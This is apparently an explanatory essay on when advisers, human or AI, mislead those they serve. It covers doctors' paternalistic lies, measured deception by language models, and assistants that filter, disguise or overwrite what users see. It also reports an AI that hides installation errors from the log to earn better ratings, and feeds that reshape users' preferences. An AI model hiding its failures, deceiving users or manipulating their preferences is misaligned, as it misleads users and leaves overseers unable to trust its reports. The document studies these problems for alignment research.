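In Kőszegi's main model, the adviser's information varies continuously. Suppose a cancer patient's prognosis, s, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Aggressive treatment is best if s is above 0.5, and palliative care, which aims only to relieve suffering, is best if s is below 0.5. The right choice gives the patient a physical outcome of s, and the wrong one lowers this by 4 times the distance between s and 0.5. Total utility is a weighted sum, with a weight of three quarters on anticipation and one quarter on the physical outcome.

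The doctor can credibly convey nothing beyond her recommendation. If some way of recommending aggressive treatment sounded more hopeful than another, she would always use it, and the patient would learn nothing more from it. But a patient who hears "palliative care" infers from the recommendation itself that his prognosis is poor. Kőszegi proves that the doctor therefore recommends palliative care too rarely. Her cut-off is the prognosis at which the extra hope from recommending aggressive treatment balances the physical harm.

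With these numbers, the cut-off is 0.25 instead of 0.5. A patient who is told to fight the cancer expects a physical outcome of about 0.46, and one who is told to have palliative care expects about 0.13. The difference in hope is 1/3, which adds 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25 to utility. At a prognosis of 0.25, aggressive treatment lowers the physical outcome by 4 × 0.25 = 1, which subtracts the same amount, 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. Half of the patients who should have palliative care therefore get aggressive treatment.

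The average physical outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and average anticipation falls by the same amount because the patients know how the doctor behaves. If anticipation made up only half of total utility, the cut-off would be about 0.39 and the loss would be smaller. Patients with stronger feelings therefore get worse advice and feel worse on average.

The distortion depends on recommendations conveying good or bad news. Kőszegi shows that it disappears if the achievable outcome is the same in every state, as when people know that their electricity will soon be back whatever caused the power cut. The distortion can also be smaller when the patient knows less about what a recommendation implies. A patient who has heard that doctors send only the worst cases to hospital will be terrified if his doctor sends him there, so the doctor becomes more reluctant to send him.

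### When the doctor makes the choice

In Dessein's model, a principal loses nothing by letting an adviser who shares her goals decide. But delegating can make her worse off when beliefs matter in themselves. In the earlier example, patients are either ill or well. If the treatment is now worth only 1.5 to the ill, a patient who decides for himself and learns nothing from the doctor takes it, for an average total of 2 + (1.5 − 1)/2 = 2.25.

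If the doctor decides, treating an ill patient reveals that he is ill and yields 1.5. Leaving him untreated lets him believe he has at least an even chance of being well, and yields at least 2. She therefore treats nobody, and the average total is 2. A doctor who didn't know who was ill would have treated everyone and achieved an average of 2.25, so the doctor's knowledge makes her patients worse off. This assumes that patients don't take going untreated as a worse sign than being treated.

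Kőszegi's own illustration is an army defending a city that is hard to hold. Commanders who are confident of victory will fight, so a withdrawal signals weakness and damages morale. To avoid this, commanders also defend the city in most cases where they should abandon it. The soldiers realise this, so morale suffers anyway. Committing to surrender the city in every case could be better, even though this makes no use of what the commanders know.

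### Honest motives without anxious listeners

An adviser with the listener's interests at heart can have reason to mislead him if his beliefs matter in themselves or if he reasons poorly. As an example of the second case, suppose comfort is worth nothing, but a patient takes any abnormal test result as proof that he is ill. Treatment gains 3 if he is ill and loses 1 if he isn't. A result that raises the chance of illness to 10% makes treatment worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, yet he would insist on it. A doctor who can't correct the patient's reasoning does better by telling him the result is normal.

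A patient can also reason perfectly but start from a different estimate than the doctor's. Suppose the doctor thinks the patient has a 50% chance of being ill, and the patient thinks the chance is 5%. A test gives a result that is three times as likely in ill patients as in well ones. Her estimate rises to 75% and his to about 14%. The treatment is worth 2 by her estimate but about −0.45 by his, so he refuses it. If she claimed that the result was ten times as likely in ill patients, his estimate would rise to about 34% and he would accept.

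*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that two people with different starting beliefs each expect that more informative evidence will, on average, bring the other's view closer to their own. So before the test, the doctor has a reason to want the patient to see as much evidence as possible. She has a reason to exaggerate only once she has seen a result that won't persuade him.

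Honesty can also fail because the listener's preferences change between hearing the advice and acting on it. Suppose a patient wants exactly the physiotherapy he needs in the morning, but wants 0.1 less in the evening, when he decides whether to go. A doctor who shares his morning preferences has a bias of 0.1 relative to his evening preferences. Although she wants nothing for herself, she can credibly send him only two messages, as the table of biases shows.

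A temptation can be painful even if the person resists it. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, describe an adviser whose client could invest his money or spend it on a trip to Hawaii, where there is a 60% chance of perfect weather. If the adviser tells him nothing, the client invests but keeps thinking about the beach. The adviser can do better by telling him to travel on a third of the occasions when the weather is perfect, and to invest on all others. When the client hears "invest", he thinks rain and perfect weather are equally likely, so he finds the trip easier to resist. In the published version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) conclude that someone who suffers from temptation should not know what he is missing.

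### Whether the doctor deceives her patient

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the debate among philosophers about whether deception has to be deliberate. Deception is traditionally defined as causing someone to believe what is false. That definition also covers honest mistakes, so many philosophers add that the deceiver must intend the false belief and know or believe that it is false. Some also count omissions that leave a false belief in place.

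Ward and colleagues' *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) states a definition of the stricter kind in causal terms. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other to believe the claim, the claim is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. The paper defines belief by behaviour so that the definition can apply to machines. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would had it observed that the claim was true.

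The doctor who tells a trusting, ill patient that he is well meets these conditions. She knows that "You are well" is false, and he skips the treatment as a well person would. By Carey's test from the locked-room example, she also intends his belief, because the lie is worthwhile only through its effect on what he believes. The lie is worth 4, but without that effect he would know he was ill and take the treatment, and the lie would be worth 3, no better than telling the truth. Her good motives make no difference, because the definition doesn't mention harm.

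If the patient is sceptical and takes the treatment anyway, the same words are only an attempt to deceive him. If the doctor misread the test and believes he is well, she has misinformed him without deceiving him. If she says nothing and he remains uncertain, she has withheld information without giving him a false belief.

### The case for the lie and the case for commitment

The case for lying is strongest when the patient believes whatever his doctor tells him. Kőszegi finds that such a patient is better off on average than one who sees through her, and that a commitment to honesty never helps him. In the example, he averages 4 instead of 3.5. Comfort may also improve his health. Kőszegi cites research that links emotional states to immune function, depression and insomnia, and to whether patients follow their treatment. Even a doctor who cared only about physical health would therefore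 have to consider his feelings. The evidence is not decisive, however. In an earlier paper on patient anxiety, Kőszegi (2003) says he doesn't claim "incontrovertible evidence that anxiety affects medical decision-making".

The total of 4 is all comfort. Ill patients lose treatment worth 3 to them, and whether they are better off depends on whether comfort from a false belief counts as much as comfort from a true one. A patient who gave false comfort no value would score the lie at 0 and the truth at 3. A doctor with his complete utility function would know this, but as we have seen, she couldn't learn it from his choices about treatment.

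The doctor also sees only the medical consequences of the lie. An ill patient who thinks he is well may put off making a will or visiting his brother. If this lowers his utility by 2, the lie is worth 2 and the truth 3. She can't ask how much the truth would matter to him without hinting at what it is.

Patients also differ. Glycopantis and Stavropoulou (2017) model a doctor who doesn't know what type of patient she faces. In the present example, if half of patients valued comfort at 4 and the other half at 0, a believed lie would be worth 2 on average, and she would do better to tell everyone the truth. If nine in ten valued it at 4 and the rest at 0, the lie would be worth 3.6 on average, and she would lie to all of them, including the one in ten who would lose 3 by it.

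Once people suspect that doctors lie to reassure the ill, reassurance comforts healthy patients less too. A doctor considering only the patient in front of her takes his trust as given and ignores this effect, so her choices can leave all of her patients worse off. If the patient could choose before the test between this doctor and one who had committed to telling the truth, he would choose the truthful one, because his expected utility is 3.5 with her and 3 with the other.

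It is hard to make the commitment believable. Kőszegi suggests professional norms, but these work poorly where an expert's value lies in judging cases that nobody could describe in advance. A cruder commitment is to do the same thing whatever one knows. His example is the US Department of Homeland Security, which kept its terrorist threat level high even when it had little sign of danger. If it had raised the level only for serious threats, each warning would have caused so much fear that officials would have issued too few. Lipnowski and Mathevet point out that the law can also create commitment, for example by giving patients the right to see their test results.

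Even without such a law, it helps if the doctor can prove the result. If the patient knows that she has the result and could show it to him, she will show him a good one, so he infers from her silence that he is ill. This inference fails if the result might not have arrived. Suppose it has arrived half the time, and she shows only good results. A patient who sees nothing then thinks he has a one in three chance of being well. He still takes the treatment, so an ill patient gets 4/3 + 3, or about 4.3, if she pretends not to know, and 3 if she shows him the bad result. Kőszegi finds that the doctor may still reveal very bad news if the patient would otherwise make a serious mistake.

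Complete honesty isn't always the best commitment. In the example, comfort rises in proportion to the patient's belief, so uncertainty neither helps nor hurts him. Lipnowski and Mathevet consider a patient who dislikes certainty about his health, and for whom no available treatment is strong enough if he is definitely ill. They find that the best policy may include deliberate false positives. With one choice of numbers in their model, the doctor recommends drastic action to every ill patient and to a third of the healthy ones. If half of patients are ill, a patient who gets this recommendation is 75% sure he is ill. Ill patients keep some hope, and the healthy patients who hear "no treatment" can be certain they are well.

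Patients know about this policy, so they assign the correct probability to being ill, given what they have heard. But a healthy patient who gives up smoking on the doctor's recommendation behaves as if he were ill. Under a definition that infers belief from behaviour, he may therefore count as having a false belief, even though he has made no error.

### Language models as advisers

Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception in conversations between language models. In one task, a model played a seller who knew the true features of a house and tried to persuade a buyer, also played by a model, to come to a viewing. The researchers' measure, belief misalignment, is how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after each statement. It matched human judgements of deception better than the four earlier measures they tested.

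Across eight models and four kinds of conversation, they found deception in about 26% of turns even when the instructions seemed harmless. Models trained on human feedback, the usual method of making them safe and helpful, still deceived at an average rate of 43%. These figures don't show how often a model would lie for a user's own good. A seller who wants a viewing has a goal of its own, so its motive is closer to that of Crawford and Sobel's biased sender than to the doctor's. The listeners were also built to be trusting, and an adviser gains most from misleading a credulous listener.

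Training on users' ratings could give a model a stronger reason than the doctor's to reassure people falsely. Suppose comfort is worth only 1 times the probability the patient assigns to being well. A doctor who shares his utility function would tell him the truth, because treatment is worth 3 and a believed lie only 1. But if the patient rates the conversation by how he feels as soon as it ends, the benefit of treatment comes too late to affect the rating, so the lie scores 1 and the truth 0.

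Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training signal, and reported 77.6% less deception than in other models trained to follow instructions. In the doctor example, such a penalty would work as a commitment to honesty. An ill patient who believes the doctor's lie ends up with a belief as far from the truth as possible. If that carried a penalty of 2, the lie would score 4 − 2 = 2 and the truth 3. An adviser trained this way would no longer have exactly the patient's utility function. Patients who could see through a lie would gain, averaging 3.5 instead of 3, while those who would have believed it would average 3.5 instead of 4.

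## The assistant that hides what the human could see

The doctor had a reason to mislead her patient because his beliefs affected his utility directly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant that shares the human's utility function sometimes has a reason to hide information even when the human's beliefs affect utility only by guiding action. As in the file deletion game, each side sees only part of the world, but here the assistant's actions can also affect what the human sees.

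In the simplest example, an assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors, on a machine with logging off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she expects −0.5 from the experiment, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns logging on, as one would hope, even though this exposes its failures.

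### What counts as interference

An action interferes with the human's observations if the assistant could take another action that has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives her a more informative signal. This definition excludes cases where the assistant withholds information because providing it would hinder the task.

One signal is less informative than another if someone with the better signal could turn it into the worse one by discarding detail or adding noise, but nobody could do the reverse. From a thermometer reading of 37.2 degrees, for example, one can produce the report "above 37", but one can't recover 37.2 from the report. Write P(x | s) for the probability of signal x in state s. A second signal, with probabilities P̂, is at most as informative as the first if

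$$\hat P(y\mid s)=\sum_x F(y\mid x)\,P(x\mid s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

where F(y | x) is the probability of turning x into y. F is the same in every state, so whoever adds the noise doesn't need to know the state.

If the assistant has no private information, it never needs to interfere. In any optimal policy pair where it hides something, it could show the better signal instead and the payoff would stay the same. The human knows everything the assistant has observed, so she knows when it would have hidden something, and she can add the same noise herself and act as she did before.

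### Hiding data to convey something

Suppose the human asks her computer for a list of available CUDA versions. Ten versions exist, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. Installing an available, compatible version is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it.

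If one of four available versions is compatible, a human who sees all four has a one in four chance of choosing it. If the assistant removes the three that won't work, she will always choose correctly. Each removal is interference, because the assistant could have left the version on the list without penalty. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal policy pair in this game includes such removals, even though the human makes no mistakes. She doesn't need to know about the filter, since she can assume the list is complete and install anything on it.

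If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair without interference, much as messages restored deference in Garber and colleagues' file deletion game. Messages from her to the assistant change nothing here, because the assistant already has the information she lacks. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice. Reading messages takes time and effort, and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other, whereas a list of working versions needs no explanation.

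### Why more information seems to hurt

A single decision-maker never does worse on average by learning more before choosing, because they can ignore what they learn. The CUDA example seems to contradict this theorem, since the human does better with a less informative list.

If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shortened list which versions will work, which she could not learn from the full list. If she knows only that it removed some versions, perhaps at random, she loses facts about availability and gains nothing. Removing versions is the assistant's only way of communicating what it knows, and requiring it to show her everything would prevent that.

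Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, for policies. A policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects on the world and on reward but give a more informative signal to a human who knows which policy the assistant is following. Under this definition, removing versions at random counts as interference, but removing the incompatible ones does not. They prove that every game of this kind has at least one optimal policy pair with no policy-level interference.

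The proof starts with the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state of the world. If another policy gave her a strictly better signal, she could add noise to the signal and act as before, so the second policy would also be optimal. But it would leave her less uncertain than the first, which is a contradiction. Two parties who share a payoff therefore never need to destroy information overall, which extends the theorem about single decision-makers.

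An assistant may still need to overwrite accurate data. Suppose a gauge shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An assistant with a good idea of the temperature can replace the random number with its own estimate. Each replacement erases a genuine signal, but a human who knows the policy ends up better informed. The definition of interference also has an odd consequence. An assistant that knows a door is locked, and doesn't try the handle while the human is watching, counts as interfering with her observations, because trying it would have shown her that the door is locked.

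The result depends on no one else having a different goal. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers games between an attacker and a defender. In these games, an informed AI that shares the defender's objective can lower the defender's utility, because the attacker adapts to what he expects the AI to communicate. In some games, the AI must reveal part of what it knows and withhold the rest to help the defender without helping the attacker.

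### Hiding data to learn a preference

An assistant may also hide data because the human knows something the assistant needs to know. Suppose the human is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. Each machine is built for work on either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and is made by either AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about whether a machine is GPU or CPU and a little about who made it, but the assistant knows neither preference. She chooses now, and later the assistant will choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. The right choice is worth 1 now and 10 later.

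Suppose both of the machines on offer now are CPU machines, one AMD and one Intel, and her possible preferences are equally likely. If she sees this, she picks her favourite processor, and the assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. But the assistant can make one of the machines look like a GPU machine:

| What happens | Value now | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees two CPU machines and picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
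| She sees an apparent GPU machine and a CPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees two CPU machines and can send a message | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With the disguise, she chooses by her GPU preference, so she gets the processor she likes only half the time. But the assistant learns what it needs for the later choice. With these preferences, the disguise is worthwhile whenever the later choice is worth more than 1.

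This is interference even at the level of policies. It is consistent with the theorem because an optimal policy pair without interference also exists. The human and the assistant could agree that when she sees two CPU machines, she picks the first if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. This plan also averages 10.5, but it requires her to choose a machine she may like less to send a coded signal. Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. They say a human acts naively if she takes the best immediate reward when her choice won't affect the state of the world. If she acts naively, every optimal policy pair in this game involves interference.

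The assistant still has an incentive to hide information even if it can send messages to the human, because she still reveals nothing about her GPU preferences by picking her favourite CPU. If she can send messages too, she can state her preference, and the assistant has no reason to hide anything. An assistant with only one decision to make can just ask her, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind one with so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden.

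### Hiding data to prevent mistakes

Even when neither side has private information, the assistant may hide data to make the human's choice easier. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual page, from which she learns which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, from which she learns only which is better. Showing only the summary is interference, because anyone with the manual page could write the summary.

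A human who never errs gets 4 on average either way. Emmons and colleagues instead assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she is more likely to choose correctly when more is at stake. If the options differ by d in expected utility, she picks the better one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where a higher β means a more reliable human. With β = 1, the results are:

| What she sees | Difference, d | Chance of error | Average utility |
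|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |

The manual is worth 3.86, the average of 6.99 and 0.73, so the assistant shows her the summary. Messages wouldn't help, because neither side knows anything the other doesn't.

The gain is less than 2% and depends heavily on the model of human error. The manual makes it just as clear which setting is better, so a real person might ignore the size of the difference. In this model, less reliable people benefit least from simpler information. With β = 0.5, she would err 12% of the time with the summary, and the manual is worth 3.71 compared with 3.52 for the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that a sufficiently unreliable human never does worse with the extra information. Hiding it helps only when she is fairly reliable,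 and their general result for such people covers only details that wouldn't change which option is best.

There is some evidence that altered observations help real people. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) had 12 people try to keep a lunar lander level in a video game. Players let it tilt too far, apparently because they underestimated small tilts. An assistant learned from each person's play how they misread the tilt indicator, then exaggerated the displayed tilt to compensate, and the lander's average tilt fell. Everyone played without the assistant first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although Reddy and colleagues report that performance improved sharply when the assistance began.

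This exaggeration isn't interference under Emmons and colleagues' definition, because the displayed angle is false at face value but no less informative than the true one. Each true angle has its own displayed angle, so anyone who knew the rule could work out the true angle from the display.

### What hiding conveys and destroys

Emmons and colleagues simulate a human choosing one of five products. Each product has two attributes, which are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and its utility is the sum of the two. The human can see only the first attribute. The assistant can see the second attribute of some products, and it hides a fixed number of products from her. She then chooses among the rest by the attribute she can see, with Boltzmann errors. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second attributes, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

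Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 simulations to estimate the average payoff in each setting. They first let the assistant see the second attributes of two products and varied the human's reliability. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more reliable, hiding four products wasted more of what she could see. They then varied how many second attributes the assistant could see. When it saw none, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. The more it saw, the more products it had reason to hide, up to a limit.

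For a human who always picks the highest visible first attribute, the rules of the game give these exact averages:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second attributes | Sees two | Sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

When the assistant sees all five products and hides two, the second attribute of the product she picks rises from 0.50 to 0.67 on average, because the assistant has removed the worst ones. The first attribute falls from 0.83 to 0.75, because she has fewer products to choose from. If the assistant could tell her the five second attributes, the two attributes of her pick would total 1.48 on average, more than she gets however many products it hides. The simulated human follows a fixed formula, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people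 to future work.

### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy need not end up with false beliefs. They prove that if she also knows the rules of the game, she can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 30% likely happen 30% of the time. She does this by treating the policy as part of the process that produces her observations. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, she also needs to know how it changes.

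Suppose half of all CUDA versions are available, and half of those are compatible. If the assistant removes the incompatible ones from the list, three quarters of all versions are missing, including the quarter that are available but incompatible. A human who knows the policy therefore correctly gives a missing version a one in three chance of being available, while a human who takes the list at face value concludes that it is unavailable.

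The second human still installs a version that works, so her mistake does no harm in this game. It could harm her elsewhere, for example if she concludes that she can no longer get a version that another of her machines needs. In her case, the filter arguably also meets the definition of deception that applied to the doctor. She believes that an available version is unavailable, the assistant knows this is false, and the filter steers her choice by giving her this belief.

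Emmons and colleagues point out that she can form calibrated beliefs without knowing the assistant's exact policy, as long as she has accurate probabilities for the policies it might have. If half of all assistants filter their lists and she knows this, she gives a version missing from the list a 20% chance of being available. This is right on average across assistants, but too low if hers filters and too high if it doesn't.

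Many users won't know even this much. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) calls it "unrealistic" for a human evaluator to know an AI's precise policy. In the paper's example, an AI installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. A human rates the results from the log, and training reinforces whatever she rates highly. If the log doesn't mention an installation, the AI either never attempted it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks a hidden error is unlikely enough, the AI learns to hide errors, and she overestimates how well it has done.

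This AI maximises how good the results look to her, so it doesn't share her utility function. An assistant that maximised how good the results actually are would turn logging on, as in the first example. But a user who notices that something is missing may not be able to tell whether the assistant removed it for her benefit or to improve its ratings.

People also tend to infer too little from omissions. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which informed senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was missing. Someone who uses an assistant every day might learn its habits from how its choices turn out, but not if she never discovers what it left out.

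Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could tell users when they are interfering and let them override it. A note under the CUDA list that incompatible versions are omitted would do this without making the list less useful. The cluster assistant can't be as open. A human who knows that it sometimes disguises machines may still do best to choose by what she sees, because the machines may be genuine. But if it told her that this particular choice was disguised, she would have no reason to choose by her GPU preference, so her choice wouldn't reveal that preference to the assistant.

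## The user whose preferences can be changed

The cluster assistant disguised a machine to find out which kind of processor its principal preferred, but its actions could not change that preference. An agent that picks someone's videos or plans their meals every day may well change what they want. "The principal's utility function" then no longer refers to a single function, so an agent built to share it has to share the one the principal had at a particular time.

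*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and even less clear if it has spent the time in between soothing her worries about her health because this made her easier to satisfy. Alice is now content, but this change would have horrified her when she made the first request.

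### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The Markov decision processes behind Turner and colleagues' theorem score each outcome with a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues use a family of reward functions instead, one for each cognitive state θ that the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The agent's action can change both the state of the world, s, and the person's cognitive state, with probabilities

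$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" uses a dynamic reward Markov decision process to model a person whose preferences can change. Each reward function rates every possible step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent someone's views about how others should treat them after they have changed.

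In the paper's main example, a feed can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to his original self. He rates each step as follows:

| | Feed shows conspiracy theories | Feed leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The original Bob wants the feed to leave him alone even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist wants to see the material even if he has stopped believing it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous, as the totals over ten steps show:

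| Whose ratings count | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −1,000 | +100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | +100 |

In the last row, the original Bob rates the first step at −100, and the conspiracy theorist rates each of the other nine at +100. Over two steps, showing him the material totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, so the feed would leave him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the feed would convert him, as it would over any longer period.

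Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to this kind of scoring if they learn by trial and error to maximise total engagement, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The system has to predict how users will respond, including how their tastes will change.

One could accept the result because, if the ratings are right, Bob has one bad step and nine that delight him. But the total adds ratings from two selves who may not be using the same scale. Each self could also change the outcome by exaggerating, and neither would have a reason to stop. If the original Bob had rated the material at −900, the ten-step total for showing it would be 0, and the feed would not show it. If the conspiracy theorist then raised his own rating to +200, the total would be 900, and the feed would convert Bob again.

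Maximizing the sum of a user's ratings can even go against a preference she holds in every mood. To illustrate another of the paper's examples, suppose that each message from an app puts a user in a generous mood for the next step, and that she rates everything 20 points higher in that mood. In her ordinary mood, she rates a step at 5 without a message and 0 with one. In the generous mood, she rates them at 25 and 20, so in both moods she would rather not get the messages. But over ten steps, if the app adds up her ratings as she gives them, it scores 50 by sending no messages and 185 by sending one at every step except the last.

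### Scoring by the preferences held at the start

An obvious remedy is to find out what Bob wants before the feed acts, and score every step by those preferences. The feed then does not convert him, because converting him scores −1,000 and the ratings he would give later do not count.

This remedy depends on when the system learns his preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the feed keeps showing him conspiracy content. If he happened to stop believing the theories, it would convert him back, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again at regular intervals doesn't necessarily help, since a Bob who is still a conspiracy theorist will ask for more of the same. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns at the outset what its user, Charlie, wants. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point,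 the chatbot may encourage patterns he would otherwise have come to question.

Lock-in can also harm people whose preferences would have changed for ordinary reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system closely tied to its users' past preferences becomes steadily more misaligned as those users and their society change.

Although the score ignores later preferences, the agent may still have an instrumental control incentive on them. Carroll and colleagues give an example from a cooking game, in which a robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups. Doing any task makes her like it more. If she puts an onion in a pot, she will want to handle onions more often and will deliver fewer soups. A robot that maximises her initial preferences therefore blocks her from picking up the onion, even when using it would help them both.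 The causal path is

robot's action → her later preferences → what she does → score by her first preferences

An assistant that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also cause the person to lose those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike it. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition gets him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although he now rates each step at −10.

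The change in Derek's preferences adds nothing to the assistant's score, so it is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of an incentive for influence that includes such side effects. An objective creates an incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, the assistant has an incentive to influence Derek's preferences even though it gains nothing from the change.

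An assistant that judged its plans at each step by Derek's preferences at that time would stop encouraging him once he was unhappy. The same rule would leave Bob a conspiracy theorist, because he now likes being one.

### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
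|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each step | Making the person easier to satisfy | Converts Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final reward | Those held at the end, applied to every step | Any change that makes the person approve in retrospect | Converts Bob even with one step |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Whatever serves the first preferences | Locks in a Bob who is already converted; makes Derek miserable |
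| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Whatever serves those preferences | Still pushes Derek into poetry; can't count improvements the system brings about |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the system | None | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for the next step only | Influence that pays off at once | Serves clickbait; gives up long-term planning |
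| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Whatever serves that set | Somebody has to choose it; can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Only what every possible self accepts | Often allows only inaction |

Under some simplifying assumptions, training a language model on human feedback resembles the final reward objective. People compare answers after reading them, so an answer that wins their approval by flattering them or hiding information gets as high a score as one that deserves it. If we treat each whole answer as one step, the same training looks myopic, because it rewards only the next answer.

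Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among these policies, the agent picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which is better, but they and the present Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst. The agent may therefore encourage Taylor towards either career.

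Leaving Bob alone is the only policy that passes, because the original Bob rates each showing as 110 worse than inaction. Inaction passes by definition because it is the baseline for every policy, even though the conspiracy theorist rates it at −100 a step.

This rule also lets Bob's possible selves veto an action, even those that only the system could create. Suppose the feed could show Bob a fact-checker's website, which the original Bob would rate at +20 and the conspiracy theorist at −200. ParetoUD forbids showing it, even if Bob would never become a conspiracy theorist unless the feed made him one. Dropping such selves from the comparison would solve this, but the designer would first have to decide which of Bob's possible selves result from improper influence.

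ParetoUD and the objectives based on natural shifts also depend on a clear definition of "doing nothing." A feed has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues treat a feed of ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example, and acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Longer and shorter horizons

A system that plans only one or two steps ahead and scores each step by Bob's current preferences would not try to change them, so some researchers have proposed keeping systems short-sighted. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to bring about. It also removes the incentive for influence whose gains take many steps to exceed its losses. For example, if changing a user's tastes loses 1,000 points at first and gains 1 point per step afterwards, the system comes out ahead only after more than 1,000 steps.

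But over a long enough horizon, even a small gain per step makes changing the user's preferences worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a person with two possible reward functions who can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the system can get a higher average rating per step from the changed person than from the unchanged one, then changing the person is optimal under real-time reward when the horizon is long enough.

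Shortening the horizon can also create an incentive for influence. Clickbait earns an immediate click but makes users trust the feed less afterwards. A system that optimizes only the next step always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the later loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon may also reward a system for encouraging addictive habits that a short-sighted one would never discover, so removing one kind of influence may introduce another.

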